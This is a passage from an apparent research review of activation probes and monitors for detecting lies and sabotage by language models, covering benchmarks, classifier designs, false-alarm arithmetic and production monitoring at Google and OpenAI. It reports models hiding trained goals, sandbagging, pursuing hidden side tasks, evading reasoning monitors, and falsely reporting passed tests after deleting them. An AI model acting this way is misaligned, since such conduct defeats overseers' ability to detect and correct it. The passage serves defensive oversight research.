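*Beyond Liars' Bench* trained probes on DolusChat and tested them on four of the seven datasets. It varied the classifier's flexibility, lie typology, depth and sparsity. Lie typology is whether the deceptive training examples are fabrications, omissions or exaggerations. Depth is whether the probe reads a layer 20% or 66% of the way through the model. Sparsity concerns the form of the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites them as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

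These are the AUCs on Mistral for an ordinary logistic probe and, at the deeper layer, for the two other kinds of probe:

| Kind of lie | Logistic, 20% depth | Logistic, 66% depth | Follow-Up, 66% | Upper-Bound, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

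Using the deeper layer made detection better for lies about the model's role or its secret, but worse for wrong answers to hazardous questions. More flexible classifiers did not consistently help.

The paper also reports recall, the share of lies flagged, at a probability threshold of 0.5. These figures are hard to interpret because they come without false positive rates. At the shallower layer, the logistic probe caught 96% of the lies in the harm-pressure choices, but its AUC was only 0.64, so it must also have flagged at least a third of the honest responses.

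To test sparse activations, the researchers switched to Gemma-2-27B and expanded its activations to 131,072 features. The logistic probe's average AUC was about 0.50 with the original activations and 0.48 with the sparse ones, so there was hardly any signal for the sparse form to improve. Gemma 2 is not one of the benchmark's four models, and the benchmark has no convincing-game data from Mistral. Some of these probes were therefore presumably applied to lies that another model wrote, which makes the results weaker evidence about whether probes can detect a model's own lies.

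No type of training lie worked best in every case. At the shallower layer, exaggerations worked best for the convincing game, fabrications for harm-pressure choices and omissions for knowledge reports. At the deeper layer, fabrications worked best for the convincing game and omissions for both harm-pressure sets. For the gender secret, leaving out DolusChat altogether worked best at both layers. Mixing all the types was never best, and at the shallower layer it was the worst. The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

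They interpret the very low scores on knowledge reports to mean that models represent false denials and fabrications in opposite ways. The wording of the denials seems a simpler explanation, at least for Llama.

### Does variety help with new kinds of lie?

The most encouraging evidence comes from *The Geometry of Lies*, which trained probes on one of six datasets (five from Liars' Bench and one of instruction pairs) and tested them on the other five. Their average AUC was 0.732. Training on five datasets together and testing on the sixth raised the average to 0.850. Without the knowledge reports, the improvement was larger, from 0.758 to 0.915. Training on real examples of several kinds of lie can therefore help a probe detect another kind, though these probes also had more training data.

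Easier ways of adding variety have helped less. When Cooney and colleagues replaced the standard training set with the more varied data from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the median balanced accuracy across their models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

*The Geometry of Lies* varied the role-play instead. Its detector is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The researchers added characters who falsely deny knowing things, along with honest counterparts. This raised the AUC for knowledge reports on Llama from 0.593 to 0.912, but other tests suggest the repair was incomplete. A detector made only from the new characters flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials. On responses with identical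 wording, the improved detector had an AUC of 0.721, within the range that random directions reach. Asking the characters 150 varied questions instead of 30 similar ones lowered the average AUC over five datasets from 0.899 to 0.881.

The same researchers got better results with a more targeted approach, comparing Llama's activations on questions it could answer with those on questions nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question so that the detector could not rely on the wording of the reply. The detector's AUC was 0.793 on Llama's identically worded denials and 0.840 on Mistral's, both above the random range. Its AUC was barely above that range on Qwen and not above it on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test.

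This may explain why variety helps more with new styles than with new kinds of lie. Adding text written in the style of pirates or poets teaches a probe to ignore style, which is unrelated to the label. With a new kind of lie, the cue that used to mark deception may be absent or may mark honesty instead, and more examples help only if they break the link between that cue and deception. A developer can have a model write in a dozen styles in an afternoon, but has to know about a kind of lie before collecting examples of it.

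Even a less drastic change lowers the detection rate at strict thresholds. When *AgentDecept* tested detection of concealment and equivocation as well as falsification, the share of deceptive runs caught at the 2% false alarm limit fell from 56.8% to 35.9%, although the AUC was still 0.943.

Lies that come from training may be even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as doing badly on mathematics questions in English, and kept only responses in which the model's reasoning showed that it knew what it was hiding. The standard instruction-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on these, even though the researchers fitted a new probe to each model. The accuracy of their own "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A judge that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the responses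 were selected for what their reasoning showed.

They then gave an untrained model the gender secret in its instructions, to test whether the training or the kind of lie had caused the low scores. The standard probe still scored 0.50, so it failed on this kind of lie even without the training. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training had caused its low score.

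## Which layers, tokens and classifiers a detector uses

Most probes in the earlier experiments are logistic regressions that read a single layer. Some of their failures could come from reading too few of the model's activations rather than from unsuitable training data. *Telling FIBS* (FAR.AI, October 2026) tests this with larger classifiers that read six layers and many tokens at once. These larger classifiers did far better than simpler ones on one large model, but the best classifier varied on other models.

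### Four ways to read the same activations

The researchers compared four classifiers. All of them read the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

- The **linear ensemble** fits one logistic regression per layer to the last token of the response and averages the six scores.
- The **MLP ensemble** reads the same token, but each layer's classifier is a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) with 256 intermediate units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The score can therefore depend on combinations, such as a feature that indicates a lie only when another is present.
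- The **EFC probe** (early-fusion covariance) joins the six layers' activations at each token into one long list and compresses it to 64 numbers. It then computes averages over the tokens, and also which numbers rise and fall together from token to token. It ignores the order of the tokens.
- The **axial probe** is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. It arranges compressed activations in a grid with one cell for each layer and token. Four times over, it updates each cell with information from earlier tokens at the same layer, then from other layers at the same token.

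The axial probe needs much less computation because it updates along one axis at a time. With 50 tokens and six layers, comparing every cell with every other would take 300² = 90,000 comparisons, whereas the axial probe makes 6 × 50² + 50 × 6² = 16,800 per round.

These are the sizes and AUCs for Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on held-out examples from the training dataset:

| Classifier | Tokens read | Trained parameters | AUC |
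|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Last one | 25,000 | 0.925 |
| MLP ensemble | Last one | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
| EFC | All in the last user and assistant turns | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial | All in the last user and assistant turns | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

The first two AUCs are averages over the six single-layer classifiers, so the combined scores may have higher AUCs. The EFC probe has half as many parameters as the MLP ensemble, so size alone doesn't explain its advantage. It uses more tokens and combines the layers before scoring them, but the researchers did not vary these two differences separately.

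The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the two ensembles. All four classifiers did best at the highest learning rate the researchers tried, and the ensembles were still improving at that rate. The researchers acknowledge that a wider search would probably have helped the ensembles.

### The training data

The dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 conversations in 28 families, half of them deceptive. Almost all of its falsehoods contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the label is the same for every competent model and the researchers can reuse the data without checking what each model believes.

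About three quarters of the conversations come from existing datasets, with an extra question such as "Did you answer accurately?" added at the end of each. "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer and "No" is a lie after an honest one, so a classifier cannot succeed just by recognizing that the first answer was false or by favouring one reply.

Increasing the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 conversations raised the AUC for detecting sabotage in all 12 combinations of classifier and large model, but by at most 0.01 in ten of them. The largest gain, 0.175, was for the MLP ensemble on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. This gain may reflect unstable training more than the extra data, since the chosen training settings were also unusually ill-suited to this combination.

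Adding families helped even less once the dataset was large. With 39,000 conversations in total, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUC on Qwen3.5-397B by at most 0.005. This seems to conflict with the earlier evidence that training on several kinds of lie helps with new kinds. But 19 of the 28 families use the format with an added question, so doubling the number of families may not double the variety.

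### Detecting sabotage by AI agents

The main test used AI agents, which complete tasks in many steps with tools. The user gave every agent an ordinary task. In some episodes, the system prompt also included a hidden side task that the user had not asked for.

The researchers ran 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, each 25 times with a side task and 25 times without, using nine models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 (Nvidia) and Kimi families. They also ran 628 computing tasks from BashArena, each once honestly and once with each of four side tasks, using the largest model of each family.

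After every step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?". They ran the classifier once with "No" as the agent's reply and once with "Yes", then subtracted the "Yes" score from the "No" score. If the agent has started the side task, "No" is the lie and the difference should be high. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally, such as an unusual topic, cancels out.

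Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, labelled the steps. Every step from the start of the side task counted as positive, including harmless ones, because "No" would be false from then on. Earlier steps and all steps of honest episodes counted as negative.

For comparison, several language models acted as text monitors. They read the agent's messages and tool calls and rated each step's suspiciousness from 0 to 100. They did not see the agent's reasoning or its system prompt. This table gives the share of positive steps that each detector flagged on BashArena at an FPR of 1%, with the AUC in brackets:

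| Agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 as monitor | Agent's own model as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% (0.980) | 35% (0.976) | 42% (0.957) |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% (0.972) | 51% (0.967) | 0% (0.866) |
| Kimi K3 | 92% (0.991) | 48% (0.967) | 76% (0.978) |

In the first row, the EFC probe and Claude have almost the same AUC, yet the probe flags twice as many steps, partly because text monitors give coarse scores. Nemotron's monitor flagged nothing because it gave the maximum score of 100 to 1.03% of the negative steps, so no threshold could keep false positives within 1%. The researchers chose every detector's threshold on the same steps they used for the test, so a developer who has to choose a threshold beforehand may get a different FPR.

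The probes also have an information advantage over the text monitors, because an agent's activations can reflect the hidden instruction in its system prompt, which the monitors never see. Detecting that instruction would not be enough to produce these results, because steps before the side task begins count as negative even in episodes with the instruction. On SHADE-Arena with Qwen3.5-397B, 5,875 of the 16,896 negative steps come from such episodes, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have an AUC of about 0.83. The best probe reached 0.987, and the best text monitor reached 0.977.

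*Telling FIBS* is too broad in concluding that the probes outperformed every text monitor without access to the agent's reasoning. On SHADE-Arena with Kimi K3 as the agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol flagged more positive steps than any probe at a 1% false positive rate, if requests that its provider blocked count as flags.

### No classifier was best on every model

On SHADE-Arena at a 1% false positive rate, the EFC probe was the best of the four classifiers on five of the nine models, and the axial probe was best on two. The MLP ensemble was best on the smallest Nemotron model. The linear ensemble, which has by far the fewest parameters of the four, was best on the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3 Ultra.

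AUCs differed less, and on most of the larger models all four classifiers were within 0.05 of each other. Kimi K3 was the exception, with AUCs of 0.98 for the EFC and axial probes, 0.94 for the MLP ensemble and 0.89 for the linear ensemble. Kimi K3's gap was wider on BashArena, where the EFC and axial probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 and the two ensembles scored 0.73 to 0.85.

It is unclear why Kimi K3 is different. Its chat format keeps the agent's earlier reasoning in the conversation, while the main results for the other models leave it out. But the EFC and axial probes did not outperform the ensembles on the Nemotron models even when that reasoning was kept.

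Every classifier did much worse on the smallest model of each family. The wording of the added question also mattered most on small models. Across three wordings, a classifier's AUC on SHADE-Arena varied by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more.

The most specific wording, which asks about a "hidden side task", gave the highest AUC in 40 of 48 combinations of benchmark, agent and classifier. The researchers used it for the main BashArena results, where it raised the AUC by up to 0.12 compared with the more general question. A developer who doesn't know what an agent might be hiding would have less reason to pick that wording.

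### Lies that the visible text does not reveal

*Telling FIBS* also tests falsehoods that depend on what the model believes, so no one can tell from the conversation alone whether the model is lying. The classifiers' training data contained almost no such examples.

In the first test, a hint led the model to change its answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers kept only answers that did not mention the hint, and removed the model's reasoning before reading the activations. They then asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. The EFC and axial probes consistently did better than the two ensembles. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe was close to perfect.

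A much simpler method, called self-report, also detected these lies. It compares the probabilities that the model itself gives to the admitting and denying replies, so a developer would not have needed to train a classifier.

The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. All four classifiers had AUCs of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest, so extra classifier capacity made little difference. This version of the task was fairly easy because it included only answers that a judge rated almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful. The judge also based its ratings on the text, so only a reader subject to the same censorship as the model would miss these lies.

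The third test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had been much less effective on lies that come from training. The axial probe had to separate false denials of the model's real goal from true denials of goals it did not have. Its AUC was 0.90 to 0.997 on five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that conceal an assumption about the user's gender.

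These scores are better than one might expect from the earlier failures, but still too low to catch most of the lies. When the probe wrongly flagged 2% of the honest denials, its median detection rate over the eight models was 40%, compared with 39% for self-report. The improvement over Cooney and colleagues can't be credited to the larger classifier alone, because the training data and the question changed at the same time.

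The lowest AUC, 0.63, was for a model trained to answer mathematics questions wrongly in English. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers suggest that without the example, the model may not believe it has the goal. This explanation fits both AUCs, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the lower one.

Their most informative control used a model they had trained to promote a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers but behave normally for free users. One word in the system prompt indicated which kind of customer it was serving. With the threshold set for 2% false positives, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers, which were lies, and 2% of the same denials to free users. The wording of the denials can't account for this difference. The AUC for free users was still 0.745, so some signal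 remained where the denial was supposed to be true.

The researchers removed the model's written reasoning, so the probes did not need it. But in the tests with hidden goals, the only lies the researchers kept were those a monitor had flagged from that reasoning. The results therefore show that a probe can detect some lies after the incriminating text is gone. They are weaker evidence about lies that a model never puts into words, so the claim in the paper's title that the probes "catch unverbalized deception" needs qualification.

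### Restricting a probe to chosen directions

A simple probe can also improve by using only part of the activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) They trained logistic regressions on role-play scenarios and tested them on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging.

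One method averages the activations at layer 15 over the whole response, then finds the 100 directions along which the training data varies most (its principal components). A probe restricted to a few of these directions cannot use patterns that lie along the others, including quirks of the role-play scenarios.

To see how much this could help, they added directions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUC on labelled examples from the test dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. They stopped after 8 to 15 directions on average, depending on the dataset.

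A developer without labelled test examples needs another way to choose directions. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the training examples at both extremes of each direction. They asked it to describe how the two groups differed and to rate from 1 to 10 how well that difference would carry over to other situations. They did this twice. No direction scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 both times.

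| Directions the probe can use | AUC, Insider Trading Report | AUC, Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| A few chosen with labelled test examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 100, with the probe also trained on the test dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The language model's choice of directions closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. On the other insider-trading dataset, the unrestricted probe already reached 0.874, and the choice of directions made little difference.

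Simpler ways of choosing directions did not work as well. Keeping the directions with the most variance gave much lower AUCs on the two harder datasets than choosing with labelled examples. Keeping the directions that the role-play probe weighted most heavily did about as well as keeping all of them. Even the directions most useful to a probe trained on the sandbagging data gave a below-chance AUC when the weights were learned from role-play data. This may be because some directions indicate deception in one dataset and honesty in the other.

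Yoo and Skapars conclude that robustness on unfamiliar data depends largely on which directions a probe uses. Their results support this for one model, one layer and one training dataset. The third row of the table is an upper bound, because choosing the directions in that row required labelled lies from the target dataset.

The amount of data probably explains the apparent conflict with *Telling FIBS*, where larger classifiers succeeded. In a single role-play dataset, many accidental patterns separate lies from truth, so limiting what the probe can use helps. Fewer such patterns hold across 153,000 balanced conversations, so a flexible classifier is less likely to learn one. Neither paper tests this explanation by restricting directions in a large, varied training set.

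### Sparse features and an added question

One of the SOLiD experiments compared a probe on raw activations with a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. On DolusChat, the raw-activation probe had an AUC of 0.993 and the sparse-feature probe had an AUC of 0.903, so the sparse-feature probe scored a truthful response as more deceptive than a lie about 14 times as often.

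The probe on raw activations also did better than the one on sparse features with only 300 training examples, where sparse features might have had an advantage if a few of them corresponded directly to deception. Sparse features did not help in *Beyond Liars' Bench* either, although the probes there were close to chance with or without them. There is little evidence that sparse features make a detector more accurate, but a developer who wants to inspect what it responds to may still prefer them.

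The second comparison tested the effect of an exchange that Hollinsworth and colleagues had added in their transfer tests, in which the assistant confirms that it answered truthfully. In those tests, the exchange improved the transferred detectors for Llama and worsened those for Qwen. On DolusChat it made no difference.

In *Telling FIBS*, a similar question improved every classifier on the larger Qwen models in the test with political questions. Those were newer Qwen models, and their classifiers had trained on many conversations that ended with such a question. The researchers also subtracted one reply's score from the other's, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues used a single reply. Any of these differences could explain why the question helped in *Telling FIBS* but hurt in Hollinsworth and colleagues' study.

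### Which effects repeat

Among these choices, using raw activations helped most consistently, though only two comparisons support this. Reading many tokens and layers helped less consistently. The benefit was large on Kimi K3 and in the test with hints, but small or absent in the test with political questions, and on Nemotron-3 Ultra the linear ensemble caught the most sabotage at a strict threshold.

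*Beyond Liars' Bench* and Kumar's second experiment suggest that the best layer depends on the model and the kind of lie. The classifiers in *Telling FIBS* read six layers, which avoids having to pick one, but the paper does not compare them with a classifier that reads only the best layer.

Training settings carried over between models better than the ranking of the classifiers did. The researchers chose the optimizer, learning rate and related settings on Qwen3.5-397B, then repeated the search on Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra. In seven of the eight combinations of model and classifier, the Qwen settings were best or second best. A developer can probably reuse them for a new model, but would still need labelled lies from that model to learn which classifier works best.

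## Using a lie detector as a monitor

Half of the responses in the main experiments were lies. A model in ordinary use presumably lies far less often, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms.

### How many alarms are right

The figures in this table are arithmetic, not measurements. They assume that a model gives 120,000 responses, of which 1% (1,200) are lies.

| Detector | Lies flagged | Truthful responses flagged | Alarms that are right | Lies found by reviewing as many responses at random |
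|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 80%, FPR 1% | 960 | 1,188 | 45% | 21 |
| TPR 99%, FPR 50% | 1,188 | 59,400 | 2% | 606 |

The second row is close to how the MASK-trained detector for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model performed on DolusChat. It misses almost no lies, but it flags half of all responses, so a reviewer who reads them finds only about twice as many lies per response as by picking responses at random. More than half of the first detector's alarms are false, but it is still very useful because the reviewer finds 45 times as many lies per response as by picking at random.

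If f is the share of responses that are lies, the share of alarms that are right is

f · TPR / (f · TPR + (1 − f) · FPR)

The share of the first detector's alarms that are correct is 99% when half of the responses are lies and 7% when one in a thousand is. For half of the alarms to be correct in the second case, a developer would have to lower the false positive rate to 0.08% without lowering the true positive rate.

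Monitoring agents is harder because they take many steps. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest steps and its errors are independent, 39% of honest 50-step runs will contain at least one false alarm. Real errors are probably correlated within a run, which would lower that figure, but a developer should still measure false alarms per run as well as per step.

### Setting a threshold from a small sample

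A detector can have a nonzero FPR even if it raises no false alarms in a test. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n truthful responses is (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−nq). This falls to 5% when nq is about 3, so a test with no false alarms is still compatible with an FPR of up to about 3/n. With 300 truthful examples, this limit is 1%. A developer who wants to be confident that the FPR is at most 0.1% needs about 3,000 examples, or about 3,750 for the 0.08% in the example above.

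The same limit applies if the developer tries to avoid all false alarms by setting the threshold just above the highest score in the sample. On average, 1 in n + 1 new truthful responses will still exceed that threshold.

The 300 or so examples on which Cundy and Gleave set their threshold were therefore too few to confirm an FPR below 1%. Only the much larger preference dataset had enough examples to show that a threshold that caught half of the lies wrongly flagged about 0.1% of truthful responses. In the deployment above, an FPR of 0.1% would produce 119 false alarms, compared with 1,188 at 1%.

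The TPR estimate is just as uncertain when the test set contains few lies. A detector that catches 40 of 50 known lies has a measured TPR of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. Both calculations also assume that the test examples resemble the responses the detector will be used on, and a larger sample doesn't correct for a mismatch.

### What the labels cost

Someone has to find the lies that train the detector. Cundy and Gleave give a formula for the total number of careful labels that SOLiD needs:

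m = n_train / f + n_total · (TPR · f + FPR · (1 − f))

Here n_train is the number of lies needed for training and n_total is the number of responses to be labelled. The first term is the work of checking responses at random until enough lies are found, and the second is the work of reviewing everything the detector flags. The formula also applies to a monitor that sends every alarm to a person.

The first three rows of this table use Cundy and Gleave's figures, and the last two apply their formula to rarer lies. All five assume 120,000 responses and a TPR of 80%. The FPR is 1% for a detector trained on 3,000 lies and 5% for one trained on 300.

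| Share of lies | Lies used for training | Labels to find them | Labels to review alarms | Total | Lies caught by as many random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 48,600 | 54,600 | 46% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 10,680 | 40,680 | 34% |
| 10% | 300 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 | 15% |
| 1% | 3,000 | 300,000 | 2,148 | 302,148 | All |
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 | 6,900 | 36,900 | 31% |

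When 1% of responses are lies, collecting the larger training set takes more labels than checking all 120,000 responses by hand. The same is true for any rate below 2.5%. Cundy and Gleave therefore suggest that a developer might choose a less accurate detector that needs fewer examples. The last row shows that only 14% of that detector's alarms would be right.

The longer a detector stays in use, the smaller its training set is relative to the number of responses it checks. Over 12 million responses, the detector in the fourth row would need about 515,000 labels, equal to 4% of the number of responses. But a detector can be used for this long only if it remains accurate as the model and its users change.

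Using the same labels to check responses at random would also give honesty a higher average reward than lying during training when half of the responses are lies, but this advantage disappears as lies become rarer and labels fewer. By Cundy and Gleave's formula, a lie would earn an average reward of 0.64, 0.98 and 1.55 in the first three rows, compared with 1 for the truth. (Their paper gives −0.29, 0.24 and 1.475, which do not follow from the formula.) With the detector, a lie earns −0.4 in all three rows, as long as the policy does not learn to evade the detector.

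Developers can avoid most of the search for example lies by instructing a model to lie, but detectors trained mainly on these instructed lies flagged only 2–9% of the spontaneous lies in the DolusChat tests.

### The probes behind Gemini

The best-documented use of probes in a commercial product is to detect misuse, not lying. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a user's prompt, and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes monitor only the input, so they can't show whether the model's answer is honest. The work informed misuse probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

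The paper comes closest to testing deception in a side experiment on Gemma 2 9B with 12 academic datasets. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.95 on one of them, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Because the training and test examples came from the same source, this result shows little about how well such a probe would work as a monitor.

The main experiment is relevant to lie detectors because it measures how probes perform when the text changes. Most of the probes learned from 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. The researchers then tested them on long prompts (the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens), on conversations that became malicious only after several turns, and on attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them.

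| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 43% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 36% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe (highest average over a short window) | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% | 1.2% |
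| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 9% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 0.7% |

The first probe fails on long inputs because it averages a score over every token, and a short malicious request barely changes the average of several hundred thousand tokens of harmless code. An attention probe computes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations, but the harmless tokens still outweigh the request.

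Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, but it gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm on a long prompt. If each stretch of harmless text independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, a prompt with 900,000 such stretches would set off a false alarm 59% of the time. One probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that averages the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so one odd token is less likely to trigger it.

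Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither remedy helped much with the other two shifts. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and two fifths of the disguised ones. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help with those. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

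Lie detectors that average over a whole response could plausibly have the same weakness as the linear probe, for example when a long report is accurate except for one false sentence.

The error rates also depend on how the researchers weighted different mistakes. They chose each threshold to minimize a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They had first counted it 50 times as heavily, but lowered the weight because the probes missed too many attacks. For the selected probe, the change reduced the share of short attacks missed from 17% to 9% and raised false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%.

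### What activations add to reading the text

A monitor that reads activations is worth building only if it detects something that a text monitor misses, or does the same job for less money. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) proposes judging deception probes by how much they improve on a monitor that reads only text.

For detecting cyberattacks, the probe's main advantage is its low cost. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, slightly worse than the 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run because Gemini computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues then combined the two, using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the remaining cases to Flash. With about 8% of cases sent to Flash (3% according to an appendix), the combination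 had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error are wide and overlap.

In the sabotage tests in *Telling FIBS*, using activations also seemed to improve accuracy. But the text monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether activations would help a developer who can read that reasoning.

A two-stage system is harder to build for lies than for requests for malicious software. A language model can usually identify such a request from its text, but a lie can read exactly like the truth. A second stage therefore helps only if it has the relevant facts, such as the monitored model's instructions or a log of its actions. If it had those facts, cleared 90% of the false alarms in the first example and confirmed 95% of the flagged lies, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 45% to 88%.

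### Activation monitors at OpenAI

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. The investigators check the model's actions and any available reasoning for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The document does not list lying among these targets, although it names deception as one of the behaviours that become riskier as models improve.

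OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an alarm suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Since probes need so little computing power, most of this presumably goes to the later stages.

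Activation classifiers also screen customers' requests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company added them for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. OpenAI also monitors the reasoning and actions of the successor model, GPT-6 Astra, for unauthorized behaviour and automatically stops suspicious activity. It warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be asked to review the action, but a task running through the API stops.

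Reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the more dependable ways to catch misbehaviour, but it is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

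These were mostly tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company found Astra less likely than Sol to break security restrictions overall. Still, OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing methods that examine more than the written reasoning. This strengthens the case for research on activation monitors, but it doesn't make existing lie detectors more reliable.

It also complicates one of OpenAI's encouraging results. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra's written reasoning revealing less. Another OpenAI test does not have this problem. It offered models a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task, and Sol tried in 56% of cases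 and Astra in none.

### Showing that a detector works

Estimating how many lies a monitor will miss requires a TPR measured on the kind of lie the developer is worried about. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has suitable examples of strategic deception, so no one can currently test whether detectors trained on simpler lies would catch it. They leave open the possibility that such detectors work, but argue that a developer needs evidence of this before taking costly action on an alarm, such as pausing a deployment.

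Models may not take the test scenarios seriously. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the system prompts from MASK and asked whether they were likely to meet such prompts in real use. All but Gemma found most parts of MASK much less plausible than a set of prompts from real applications. When asked what job each prompt's author probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. The researchers acknowledge that asking about plausibility may itself raise suspicion. If the models do treat the scenarios as fiction, a detector's TPR on MASK may be a poor measure of how well it detects lies told in earnest.

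Developers could instead label a response as deceptive when the model's reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models but incomplete. The labels count any deception that the model does not write down as honest. Every example labelled deceptive also contains talk of deceiving, so a detector could score perfectly by recognizing that talk. This is a practical concern with Astra, whose reasoning is less revealing.

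Another approach is to train a model to hold a known false belief and lie about it. But researchers then have to check that the training produced the belief, which is harder if the model hides it well.

It can even be unclear whether a monitor should raise an alarm. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to assess loan applications. Its training data rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically in its summaries, which got past the monitor. This could be a plan to conceal the bias or a habit that training happened to reinforce, and one can't tell which from the summaries alone.

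Smith and colleagues are more optimistic about agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. If a coding agent reports that all tests passed and the log shows that it deleted the failing ones, the report is false whether or not the model has beliefs. Such false reports may come from habit rather than strategy, but they do harm either way, and anyone with the log can label them. A developer could measure a detector's TPR on these lies today, but still couldn't test whether the result would carry over to a model that plans its deception.

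### One layer or false assurance

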